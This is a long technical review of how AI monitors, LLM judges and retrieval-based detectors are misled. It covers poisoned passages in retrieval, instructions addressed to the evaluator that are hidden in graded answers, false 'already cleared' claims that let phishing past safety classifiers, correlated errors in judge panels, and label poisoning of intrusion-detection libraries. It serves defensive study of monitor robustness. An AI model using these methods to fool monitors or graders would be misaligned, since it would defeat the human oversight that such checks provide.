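*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to a monitor's job. Five AI agents searched for evidence on 150 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims for fact-checking, and then ruled on each claim. Each search returned ten passages, of which one, three or five were false. The paper measures the drift rate, which is the share of verdicts that were wrong, excluding abstentions.

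| Agent | No attack | 1 of 10 false | 3 of 10 false | 5 of 10 false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 37.3% | 54.7% | 58.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0% | 29.3% | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.4% | 33.3% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.8% | 71.1% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7% | 34.7% | 50.7% | 66.2% |
| Overall | 7.9% | 40.2% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

One false passage in ten multiplied the overall error rate by five. Increasing the number of false passages from three to five hardly changed the error rate, and Zhan and colleagues conclude that the effect of contamination saturates early.

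That plateau comes partly from averaging across models. DeepSeek-V3 kept getting worse at about the same rate, while Qwen2.5 was already near its maximum with one false passage, though it lost many runs to technical errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with five false passages than with three, possibly because it abstained more often on the most heavily poisoned claims, which would remove them from the calculation.

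The set had equal numbers of true and false claims, so random guessing would be wrong half the time. When only three of the ten passages were false, the average agent was wrong more than half the time on the claims where it gave a verdict. This is close to breakdown in the sense of an estimator becoming totally uninformative.

Newer models drifted less when Zhan and colleagues repeated the test with five false passages on about 100 claims per model. The average drift rate was 42.5%, down from 58.4% for the older group. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate at 26.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 39.1%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest at 52.4%. All of these models date from early 2026 or before. Zhan and colleagues didn't repeat the test with one or three false passages, so we don't know whether the steep first step has become smaller.

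### What the shape of the curve means

Each claim has its own flip point, and an error curve adds them up. Let f_i be the number of false passages needed to flip the verdict on claim i, and take only the N claims that the model gets right on clean passages. If extra false passages never restore a correct verdict, the share of those claims lost at m false passages is

$$E(m)=\frac{|\{i: f_i\le m\}|}{N}$$

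The height of each step is therefore the share of claims whose flip point lies in that range, and a smooth curve can come from claims that each flip abruptly but at different points. In the overall figures from Zhan and colleagues, the error rate rises by 32 percentage points with the first false passage, 16 with the next two, and 2 with the two after that. So roughly a third of the claims flipped with one false passage against this attack, while about four in ten verdicts were still correct with five.

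A flip point of one could mean that the honest passages were almost evenly split, or that the false passage changed how the model read the other nine. The curve doesn't show which, so a researcher would have to collect the model's verdict on each passage separately and check whether the honest ones agreed.

The first false passage doesn't always cause the largest drop in accuracy. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) took 74 questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly from memory and asked them again with three passages each. When all three passages were clean, GPT-4o failed to answer 37.8% of the questions correctly. That share rose to 41.9% with one false passage, 45.9% with two and 56.8% with three. The first false passage added only three failures, and the third caused the largest increase.

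The clean passages lowered accuracy more here than the false ones did when they were added. Yigit-Sert suggests that automatic retrieval left some noise or incomplete evidence in the clean passages. This may also explain why accuracy fell only gradually as false passages were added, since the model had already lost its most fragile correct answers. The prompt also differed, telling the model to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted.

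### A false article at the top of the search results

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) reports the largest effect of a single document. The study used four fictional worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and 587 questions that a model could answer only by searching. An agent could run as many searches as it needed, up to 100 rounds, and open any article it found. In the adversarial version, one false article appeared at the top of the ten results from the first search, while all the other articles remained available.

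Accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% for GPT-5, from 48.4% to 16.7% for OpenAI's o3, from 39.0% to 8.4% for o1, and from 27.2% to 3.8% for GPT-4o. Two smaller models got almost nothing right in either version. The prompt had warned that some sources might be unreliable and recommended checking several.

People did much better with the same search tool. On 50 questions from one of the worlds, their accuracy was 98% without the false article and 93% with it. The sample is small, and the participants knew that the world was fictional and that some articles might be plausible but false. Still, their accuracy shows that the search results contained enough evidence to reach the right answer.

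The agents did little extra checking. GPT-5 made an average of 6.6 tool calls per question with the false article and 6.5 without it. In one example GPT-4o searched once, read the top article and answered with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles on the same question, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

Shah and Ozgur tested the false article only in the top position, so their results can't show whether the position caused the collapse. They present the influence of position as a hypothesis. The article was also specific, detailed and written for the topic, and it might have done as much harm in fifth place.

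Chen and colleagues found that guardrails more often miss unsafe text in the middle of a long input. That finding concerns the position of the material being judged, so it doesn't settle whether the position of a false passage matters.

Rank can matter in two ways. If an agent chooses what to open, rank affects which documents it reads, and an agent that stops after the first result gets all its evidence from that result. A monitor that always receives all k passages doesn't have this problem, but their order may still influence how much attention the model gives each one. Researchers can measure this second effect by using the same passages and changing only the position of the false one. Until someone does this for a particular monitor, its flip point should be reported with the position of the false passages.

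### Do instructions make the model ignore what it knows?

Many RAG prompts tell the model to answer only from the retrieved text. Fasolino proposes that this instruction explains much of the damage from false passages, because the model never checks them against its own knowledge.

The control runs support this for that one system. The model answered 83.7% of questions correctly when it had no passages and was told to use its own knowledge, and 77.6% when it had clean passages and the usual instruction. When it had three true but irrelevant passages, it declined all 147 questions, although it could evidently answer most of them without passages.

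However, these controls don't isolate the effect of the instruction. A direct test would give the model the same altered passages with and without "only from the context" in the prompt. The nearest comparison is with Yigit-Sert, who also tested Llama 3.1 8B but let it choose the most reliable information. In that test, one false passage in three raised the loss by about 6 percentage points over clean passages, compared with 35 in Fasolino's system. This is only suggestive, because the questions, passages and baselines all differ.

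Su and colleagues did vary the prompt, and one version told the model to rely on its own judgment if the passages seemed wrong or misleading. This helped GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and helped more as the number of false passages grew. It did little for weaker models and sometimes made them worse, presumably because their own knowledge was less reliable.

The *Synthetic Web* results show that the instruction can't fully explain the failures. Shah and Ozgur removed questions that GPT-5 could answer from memory, so there was almost no prior knowledge for a prompt to suppress. The agents failed because they didn't weigh one false source against several true ones.

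This distinction matters for monitors because they often retrieve documents when the model doesn't know about something, such as a new policy, a recent event or a company's internal rules. Letting the model use its own judgment helps little in those cases. Scepticism also reduces performance on clean tasks. When Zhan and colleagues prompted agents to scrutinise search results, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 14%, but the share of clean tasks completed fell from 83% to 54%.

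### From wrong answers to wrong verdicts

A monitor that must output "true" or "false" has only one wrong answer, so if an attacker wants the correct verdict reversed, any error achieves that. Open questions have many wrong answers, so a system can be wrong without giving the one the attacker wanted.

In Fasolino's results on other questions, the model lost 72% of its correct answers when all three passages were altered, but only 15% of all answers repeated the false content and 63% declined to commit. More than half of the answers that repeated the false content also declined to commit, so declining to commit is poor evidence that the model recognised the falsehood.

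Published rates differ in how they treat refusals. Fasolino counts a refusal as a lost answer if the model had previously answered correctly. The attack success rate used by Zou and colleagues counts only answers containing the attacker's choice, so a refusal normally counts as a failed attack. Zhan and colleagues exclude refusals, so an agent that abstains on 90 of 100 claims and gets four of the other ten wrong has a drift rate of 40%. Even on yes-or-no questions, some responses are neither correct nor the attacker's answer. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, 15% of GPT-4o-mini's responses to attacked yes-or-no questions were neither, while 20% were correct and 65% gave the attacker's answer.

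A monitor's designer has to decide what happens in those remaining cases. If the system treats a refusal as "safe", an attacker can hide a violation by confusing the model. If it treats a refusal as "unsafe", the same confusion produces false alarms. Sending refusals to a person avoids both problems, but in Fasolino's system the queue would have grown from 31 cases per hundred to 63 when all the passages were altered. Irrelevant passages would have sent every case to that queue, so an operator can't tell from a rise in refusals whether somebody is attacking the system or the search step is working badly.

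An overall error rate does not distinguish between accepting false claims and rejecting true ones. In a separate experiment on how the wording of claims affects verdicts, Zhan and colleagues found that agents wrongly accepted 43% to 46% of false claims but wrongly rejected only 7% to 15% of true ones. If a fact-checking monitor has the same bias, an attacker will find it easier to get a false claim accepted than a true one rejected, so the monitor needs a separate curve for each kind of error.

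## AI judges that read instructions hidden in what they grade

An AI judge grades other models' answers. It usually receives a question, two answers and a list of criteria, and outputs which answer is better, though some judges score one answer at a time. Developers use these verdicts to rank models, select training data and provide a reward signal in training, so whoever writes the graded text often has a reason to influence the judge. A safety monitor does much the same job, but outputs "safe" or "unsafe" instead of picking the better answer.

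### Changing the rule instead of the evidence

A verdict based on k passages can be written as

$$V=r(x_1,\dots,x_k)$$

where the x's are the passages and r is the rule that turns them into a verdict. A false passage changes one x and leaves r alone, and the flip point counts how many x's the attacker has to change. With an injected instruction, the attacker is trying to change r itself.

If nine of ten passages show that a message is dangerous but the model obeys an instruction in the tenth to answer "safe", adding ninety more honest passages wouldn't restore the right verdict. The relevant measure in this case is the probability that the model obeys, not poison occupancy. That probability depends much more on the model and the instruction's wording than on the number of honest passages.

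Developers try to prevent this with an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources that determines which instruction the model should follow when two conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats prompt injection as a failure of this ranking and describes a related property, the separation of instructions from data. A judge with perfect separation would treat a planted instruction only as text to assess. The attacker could then influence the judge only by supplying evidence, and counting passages would make sense again.

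In *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave six models PDF files containing one or two simple sums, such as 1 + 2, as multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. Some files also contained an instruction to give a particular answer, either visible or invisible to a human reader. GPT-4o followed both kinds of instruction almost every time, even when the answer it was told to give wasn't among the options. DeepSeek-V3 mostly ignored the invisible instructions but usually followed the visible ones.

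Models that reason before answering did better. OpenAI's o3 never gave the wrong answer that the instruction called for, although Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes did. When Guo and colleagues added a warning to the prompt, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered all the single-question files correctly. But the study used only four sets of questions and lists one response per condition. Its results show that an instruction can make a model give a wrong answer to a question it could otherwise answer correctly, but they are too few to estimate how often this happens.

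### How often small judges gave way

In *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (May 2025) tested two open models with three billion parameters each as judges. They used pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of questions with human judgments of which answer is better. They added text to the answer that the attacker wanted to win and counted how often the verdict changed in that answer's favour.

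| Text added to the answer | Qwen2.5-3B | Falcon3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Successful attack text, shuffled | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Plain instruction | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Text optimised to change the judge's stated reasons | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| JudgeDeceiver, an earlier optimised attack | 22.8% | 24.1% |
| Text optimised to change the verdict directly | 31.2% | 32.4% |

The first two rows are controls. Random text changed just over 1% of verdicts, and a plain instruction changed only about four percentage points more. The strongest attack was six times as effective as the plain instruction, so a test using only plain instructions can make a judge look much safer than it is.

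The models were very small, and Maloyan and colleagues' two optimised attacks relied on the judge's output probabilities, which an outsider may not be able to see. The researchers also didn't test swapping the two answers' positions, although many judges favour one position, and they don't report how many pairs they used. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing the attacks than for estimating the risk to a current monitor.

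### Newer judges rarely obey

The best current judges rarely reverse a correct verdict because of a plain injection. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, took 300 answer pairs from two benchmarks and inserted a false note addressed to the evaluator into the wrong answer in each pair. The note reversed 2.3% of correct verdicts for both Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 without reasoning. With reasoning, the figure was 1.1% for GPT-5.6 and 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, reversed 77.3% of its correct verdicts. All the judges had the same instruction to ignore claims about grading, so that instruction alone can't explain why the larger models resisted.

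Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, and Subramanian suggests that the judges treated the note as evidence against the answer containing it. That suspicion helped in this test because the note was always in the wrong answer. The test didn't cover an attacker putting a similar note in the better answer, where the same suspicion could produce a wrong verdict.

More accurate or larger models are not always more resistant. Subramanian also tested 14 decision models, which output probabilities for preset answers and generate no text. The note reversed none of DReX-Max's correct verdicts but 49% of Mercury-Decide's, although the two models were almost equally accurate on one benchmark and four points apart on the other. Among the three Kev decision models, the reversal rate rose with size, from 23% to 32% to 36%.

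*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found a similar spread among AI paper reviewers. Injections into papers that had originally scored below 8 raised the score in 9.5% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 76% for Gemini-3-Flash. The wording of the injection mattered more than how often or where it appeared, which is another reason not to measure this attack by counting copies.

The most direct evidence that training helps comes from OpenAI's *IH-Challenge*, in which Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions from different sources, while an automated process generated new attacks. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, with little loss of general ability. Because the study compares the same model before and after training, it supports a causal claim, which a comparison of Opus with Qwen cannot do. However, the trained model still failed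 about one time in seventeen on average, and the benchmarks cover much more than judging.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, tested a setup closer to a deployed monitor. They used GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three GLM models to screen 100 harmful requests, then added direct instructions or simple excuses to them. No variant got more than 6% of the blocked requests past any of these judges. When Li and colleagues sent the same inputs again without an attack, the judges changed between 4% and 8.6% of their decisions.

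That is the best argument for the view that training has made flips rare. If an injection works about as often as the judge contradicts itself, it adds little to the errors an operator already has to expect, and false evidence becomes the bigger problem. Researchers measuring injection also need repeated clean runs, or they could mistake ordinary inconsistency for a successful attack.

Rates for fixed wording are only a lower estimate of the risk, though. When Li and colleagues used an automated search that adapted the added text to the judge, it got 11 of 50 harmful requests past GPT-6 Astra. Two versions of the search succeeded on between 13 and 20 of 50 phishing emails. A monitor's verdicts may flip often if an attacker can retry freely, even if they almost never flip when careless attackers make a few attempts a day.

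### False claims that contain no instruction

Training a model to ignore instructions in documents doesn't teach it to doubt the claims in them. In the phishing test, Li and colleagues added false claims that earlier checks had already cleared the email. GPT-6 Astra then missed 33% of the phishing emails it had previously caught, and GPT-5.6 Sol missed 28%, compared with 8% to 11% for the GLM models. Adding a statement that the email was a training example made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it had previously caught.

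A claim that an email has already been cleared contains no command, so a model can follow its instruction hierarchy perfectly and still be misled. The claim reports someone else's verdict rather than giving evidence about the email's sender, links or wording, so a judge that trusts it in effect lets the attacker decide. If a monitor needs the results of earlier checks, its designer should supply them through a channel that outsiders can't write to, and tell the model to ignore such claims anywhere else.

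Fake citations also worked on judges that resisted the injected note. In Subramanian's tests, adding them to the worse answer changed about 30% of verdicts for every text-generating judge in the comparison, including Opus 5.5. One of the three kinds of citation often altered the substance of the answer, so its results are less reliable. For monitors that read retrieved documents, the citation result may matter more than the injected-note result, since plausible references are normal in those documents.

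All these experiments put the hostile text in the material being graded. A retrieved passage reaches the judge as reference material, and the judge might give it more weight for that reason, or less if the prompt marks it as untrusted. Researchers would have to test the same text in both places to measure the difference.

### Five judges reading the same page

A common response to an unreliable judge is to ask several and take the majority verdict. Suppose each of five judges flips with probability p, independently of the others. The majority flips when at least three do:

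$$P_5(p)=\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}p^j(1-p)^{5-j}$$

If p is 0.3, close to the rate for the strongest attack in the May 2025 study, and the judges fail independently, the majority flips 16% of the time, so voting cuts the risk almost in half. But if all five judges fail on the same inputs, the majority flips 30% of the time, the same as a single judge. If p is 0.6 and the judges are independent, voting raises the rate to 68%. A majority vote makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so it helps only while each judge resists more than half of the attacks.

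The robustness guarantee for a majority vote holds only when fewer than half the judges are corrupted. It doesn't apply here because one corrupted document that all five judges read may corrupt any number of them, from none to all. An attacker who controls one passage in ten could therefore control every vote. To limit the damage to one vote, the system has to give each judge different passages, as RobustRAG does.

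### How often models make the same mistakes

Judges needn't be copies of one another to fail together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly judges' errors correlate, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always err on the same items. They converted the average correlation ρ among n judges into an effective number of independent ones:

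$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The errors of ten judges built from five open models had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.56, or about 1.8.

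Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a similar result with nine judges from seven model families. On 1,000 items that asked whether one sentence follows from another, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Ambiguous items explain only a little of this, because the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges on items where at least 80% of human annotators agreed. Judges from the same company were only slightly more correlated than judges from different companies, so using judges from several companies does little to make a panel more independent.

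More elaborate voting schemes didn't solve the problem. The stable methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same difficulty on legal questions. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model scored 90.5%.

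The correlation also tends to rise as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models were more likely to share errors when both were accurate. Hossain and colleagues saw the same pattern on one of their two benchmarks when they compared frontier judges with open ones, but didn't identify the cause.

A simple model shows what this means for the panel of five. Suppose that in a share ρ of cases all five judges react identically, and that otherwise they react independently. The correlation between any two judges' flips is then ρ, and the majority flips with probability

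$$\rho\,p+(1-\rho)\,P_5(p)$$

| Chance that one judge flips | Majority, independent judges | Majority, correlation 0.56 | Majority, all fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.008% | 1.1% | 2% |
| 30% | 16% | 24% | 30% |
| 60% | 68% | 64% | 60% |

The top row is the most relevant to current judges. With a correlation of 0.56, the panel reduces a 2% flip rate by less than half. A designer who assumes independence would expect the panel to reduce it about 250-fold.

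The 0.56 correlation is for ordinary mistakes on clean inputs and may not hold for verdicts flipped by an attack. It could easily be higher under attack, because an attacker looks for text that works on all the judges. A low overall correlation can also hide a shared weakness. Hossain and colleagues relabelled a dataset so that, in 20% of cases, judges with a strong preference for one answer position tended to back the wrong answer. The panel's majority verdicts became less reliable, even though the correlation among all ten judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which would normally indicate more independence.

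Direct evidence on how panels of AI judges perform under attack is limited and mixed. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which attacks succeeded 50% to 68% of the time on average against single open models, and 27% to 44% against models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 39.4% success rate against a panel of three models, which is lower than the rates for single open models but within the range for the stronger single models. Attacks built for one open model also worked on another 50% to 63% of the time, so the models in a panel of this kind share many weaknesses, but not all. Panels probably help most against text optimised for one model, and least against a plain statement that any capable model would understand.

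Choosing judges for their diversity can make a panel less secure than its strongest judge. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier and open judges, which is a reason to mix them, but small open models can also be the easiest to manipulate. Suppose a panel has one strong judge that flips 2% of the time and two small ones that each flip 77% of the time, as Qwen3.5-4B did. Even if all three are independent, the majority flips 60% of the time, so the operator would be far safer with the strong judge alone.

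## Detectors that look up labelled examples: intrusion detection and content moderation

Some detectors keep a library of past cases with labels such as "attack" or "benign", and classify a new case using the labels of the most similar ones. The simplest method, k-nearest-neighbour classification, finds the k most similar cases and counts their labels. Newer systems give the retrieved cases to a language model and ask it to decide.

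A planted record in such a library can be accurate except for its label. Because it needs no false story or instruction, filters that look for either have little to detect. The detector also tends to retrieve the record when it examines another attack of the same type, because a true description of one attack closely resembles the next.

### Attack records relabelled as benign

*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of this kind built for network traffic. Its library held 2,000 records, 200 for each of ten classes (benign traffic and nine types of attack). Each record was a line of text with 17 measurements, such as duration and packet counts, followed by the label. For each new traffic flow, the system retrieved five records, and Mistral-7B, a small open language model,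 replied with one of the ten labels.

The researchers poisoned the library by relabelling attack records as benign and inserting them at rates from 1% to 30% of the library's size. They also tested a defence that gives each retrieved record a suspicion score and moves suspicious ones down the ranking without deleting them. The test used 499 flows, about 50 per class, and three random seeds. The main measure, macro-F1, averages the F1 scores of the ten classes, so a rare attack type counts as much as benign traffic.

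| Poisoning rate | Planted records | Macro-F1 without the defence | Macro-F1 with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 20 | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 100 | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 200 | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 20% | 400 | 0.201 | 0.186 |
| 30% | 600 | 0.167 | 0.154 |

The score falls steadily, with no sudden break. Apurba and colleagues don't report poison occupancy, but it can be roughly estimated. At the 30% rate, the library had 600 planted records and 1,800 genuine attack records. If the planted records were spread evenly among the attacks, about one in four records resembling an attack was false, which works out to slightly more than one of the five retrieved.

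The paper's headline result for the defence is "recovery", the defended score divided by the score on a clean library. Recovery is 100% at the lowest poisoning rate and 57% at the highest. Without the defence, the corresponding figures are 98% and 62%. The defence helped slightly at a poisoning rate of 1%, made no difference at 5%, and lowered the score from 10% upwards.

### How much a detector this weak can tell us

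The detector's macro-F1 of 0.270 without poisoning is very low. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, scored 0.678 on the same flows, and random guessing among ten equally common classes would score about 0.10. The attack could therefore lower the score by only about 0.17 before it reached chance level, and at the 30% poisoning rate it lowered it by 0.10. The paper's false-positive rate, pooled over all ten classes, implies that the detector mislabelled about two in three flows before any attack and about three in four at the highest poisoning rate.

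Retrieval was a large part of the problem. In a separate test with 200 flows, the nearest record had the correct class 17.5% of the time, and at least one of the nearest five did 19% of the time. Five records drawn at random from the library would include the correct class 41% of the time. The small gain from using five neighbours instead of one suggests that the five were usually near-copies of each other. The library did contain synthetic records made by interpolating between real ones, which would tend to form tight clusters.

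Macro-F1 can also hide flipped predictions when the detector is weak. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) describes a classifier of health posts on social media that learned from a few examples in its prompt. Small changes to those examples altered 67% of its predictions but moved its macro-F1 only from 0.168 to 0.181, because most of the predictions were wrong either way. So a nearly flat score at 1% poisoning is weak evidence that few verdicts changed. An operator would also want to know how many attacks the detector passed as benign, but macro-F1 mixes those misses with confusions between attack types.

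Planting one or two records left the macro-F1 unchanged to four decimal places. Apurba and colleagues attribute this to clean neighbours diluting the false one, but the planted records may never have been retrieved. The system retrieved five records for each of 499 flows, making 2,495 retrievals from about 2,000 records, so it retrieved each record only about once on average in the whole test. Planting records that resemble the traffic an attacker is about to send would be a much harder test.

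### Why the defence did harm

The most important part of the defence checks whether each record's label matches its position in embedding space. An embedding model turns each record into a point, and the defence calculates the average position of each class. An attack record relabelled "benign" still lies among the attacks, so its label doesn't match its position and the defence demotes it.

In a test of the separate components, this check alone accounted for the loss, lowering macro-F1 from 0.222 to 0.210 at the 10% rate and from 0.170 to 0.153 at the 30% rate. Apurba and colleagues explain that demoting records can push useful clean neighbours out of the list. Overlap between the classes probably made this worse, because a clean record may lie closer to another class's average than to its own. A cruder filter that discarded records below a similarity cutoff did more damage, lowering macro-F1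 to 0.188 at the 1% rate.

The researchers calculated the class averages before poisoning the library, which they acknowledge is optimistic. An operator whose library is already poisoned would have to calculate them from poisoned data, and a mean is the easiest estimate to corrupt. A geometric median would be more robust, but a median of N values breaks down after N additions. The attacker reaches that limit at the 10% rate by adding 200 "benign" records to the 200 genuine ones.

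### One hostile note among five records

Apurba and colleagues also attached hostile notes to a retrieved record. Some notes were commands, and others only claimed that somebody had already cleared the traffic. When the model received only that record, the notes flipped the label in 35% to 55% of cases. When it also received four clean records, the notes flipped the label in only 0.6% to 2.4% of cases.

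Honest passages can't outweigh an instruction once a model follows it, but here they seem to have made the model much less likely to follow it. The detector was also weaker with a single record, scoring about 0.17 on clean data, so the two settings differ in more than the number of honest neighbours.

The success rate does not measure all of the damage. With five records, the three most explicit notes lowered macro-F1 from 0.270 to between 0.230 and 0.240, and the defence then lowered it further, to between 0.161 and 0.185. The defence did not remove or edit any records, and according to the paper, the extra loss came from reordering them. The prompt places the new flow after the records, so demoting the hostile record moves it closer to that flow, which may have given it more influence.

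### How many votes should raise an alarm

A detector that counts labels needs a rule for raising an alarm, and a majority is only one option. Suppose an alarm needs t of the k votes, and s honest neighbours say "attack". Each record that the attacker replaces removes at most one of those s votes. After m replacements at least s − m remain, and the alarm stays silent only if fewer than t are left. The numbers of replacements needed are therefore

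$$m_{\text{silence}}=s-t+1,\qquad m_{\text{force}}=t$$

where the second number applies when no honest neighbour says "attack". With s = 6 and t = 2, silencing the alarm takes five replacements and forcing a false one takes two. The two numbers always add up to s + 1, so lowering t by one makes a miss one record harder to cause and a false alarm one record easier. If h honest neighbours already say "attack" by mistake, forcing the alarm takes only t − h.

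The threshold also determines how often the alarm goes off with no attacker present. If each honest neighbour of a benign flow wrongly says "attack" with probability q, independently of the others, the false-alarm rate is

$$Q_F=\sum_{i=t}^{k}\binom{k}{i}q^i(1-q)^{k-i}$$

*Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) uses a formula of this form for sensor networks in which an attacker controls some of the sensors. The table applies this formula to ten neighbours with q = 5%, and uses s = 6 for the real attack.

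| Votes needed (t) | Replacements to silence a real alarm | Replacements to force a false one | False alarms with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 8.6% |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 0.006% |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.0003% |

Neighbours that are near-copies make the same mistakes, so the real rates in the lower rows would be higher.

When attacks are rare, a low threshold can produce more false alarms than real ones. In the dataset used in the intrusion-detection study, 97.5% of the 3.5 million flows were benign. At t = 2, a thousand flows with that mix would produce about 84 false alarms and at most 25 real ones. Security teams may still prefer a low threshold. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) states in its prompt for an AI judge of security alerts that a missed attack is substantially worse than a benign event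 sent to an analyst. That reasoning holds only while analysts can keep up with the alarms, and an attacker who can force alarms with two records each can overwhelm them.

The effect of planted records also depends on how the detector selects neighbours. If it retrieves a fixed number k, planted "benign" records can push out honest "attack" records. If it counts every record within a set distance, the s honest votes remain however many records the attacker adds. To suppress the alarm, the attacker would then have to delete or rewrite honest records, although t planted "attack" records could still cause a false alarm.

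### Certificates for nearest-neighbour votes

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, proved how many poisoned records a nearest-neighbour vote can survive. If the leading label has s_a votes and the runner-up has s_b, the verdict stays the same for any number e of poisoned records up to

$$e^{*}=\left\lceil\frac{s_a-s_b+I}{2}\right\rceil-1$$

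where I is 1 if ties go to the leading label and 0 otherwise. An 8 to 3 vote survives two poisoned records and can fall to the third, as in the earlier count of replacements.

The certificate covers records that the attacker adds, deletes or rewrites anywhere in the library. Adding one record pushes out at most one of the k neighbours, and deleting one lets in at most one, so e poisoned records change at most e votes. This holds however highly the planted records rank. Jia and colleagues prove their result for majority votes, but the same argument applies to an alarm threshold of t votes: an alarm with s votes still fires after up to s − t records are poisoned.

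The guarantee is small when k is small. A unanimous vote of five neighbours withstands two poisoned records, while the lowest poisoning rate in the intrusion-detection study meant 20 poisoned records. Raising k can help, but the number of records per class limits how much. With 200 records per class in the study's library, no label can lead by more than 200 votes, so no choice of k could certify a ten-class verdict against more than 100 poisoned records, the number at the study's 5% rate.

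Jia and colleagues used k = 5,000 on two standard image datasets. They found that smaller values gave better accuracy without an attack, but that certified accuracy then fell faster as the number of poisoned records grew. Better measures of similarity ease this trade-off. With 500 poisoned records, using CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, improved certified accuracy by 43% on one dataset. The guarantee then assumes that nobody has poisoned CLIP itself.

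Operators often don't have a clean library. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) covers libraries that may already contain up to n poisoned records. Its quick check takes the k + n nearest records, removes n votes for the winning label and tests whether that label still leads. With k = 5 and n = 2, a 6 to 1 vote for "attack" among the nearest seven becomes 4 to 1, so the verdict passes the check.

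### When a language model reads the labels

These proofs don't apply when a language model reads the neighbours, because a record's influence is no longer limited to one vote. Reordering the records changed the intrusion detector's results, which would not happen if the detector counted votes.

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a content-moderation classifier from Meta. For each prompt, the classifier retrieves the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones, so counting their labels would always give a 2 to 2 tie. Instead, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B reads the four examples, along with short explanations of their labels, and estimates the probability that the prompt is unsafe.

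Chen and colleagues tested how closely the model follows its library by reversing every label and removing the explanations. This changed 99.5% of the safe prompts to "unsafe" (false alarms), but only 12.3% of the unsafe prompts to "safe" (misses). They attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training, which had already taught the model to recognise much of the unsafe content.

Reversing the whole library is an extreme test that doesn't show what one false example among four would do. The fixed quotas give some protection, because an attacker who plants only "safe" examples can fill the two safe slots but can't displace the two unsafe ones. However, the explanations are free text that the model reads, and the paper acknowledges that the classifier may be susceptible to prompt injection.

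Class-RAG's main selling point is that its library is easy to update. Adding 1,691 examples from new sources raised its score on one of those sources from 0.23 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect, without any retraining. Anyone else who can write to the library has the same influence over the system's results. *RAR* (2025) goes further by adding documents specifically to make a system reject malicious queries, so its guardrail consists entirely of the database's contents.

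Other experiments confirm that models only partly follow the labels in their examples. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B eight examples with every label reversed. Accuracy fell from 92.5% to 47.4% on film reviews and from 66.8% to 53.7% on hate speech. A classifier that copied the labels would have got almost every review wrong. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) found that reversing all the labels cut one large OpenAI model's accuracy from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models hardly changed. Training models to follow instructions made them less likely to adopt the reversed labels.

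These models are old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones. But the results show that the same false labels can change one model's verdicts without changing another's. We therefore can't infer from a 5 to 0 lead among the neighbours how much poisoning a model that reads them can withstand. The model might keep the right verdict with all five labels reversed, or switch to the wrong one because of a sentence in one record.

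### Going back to counting

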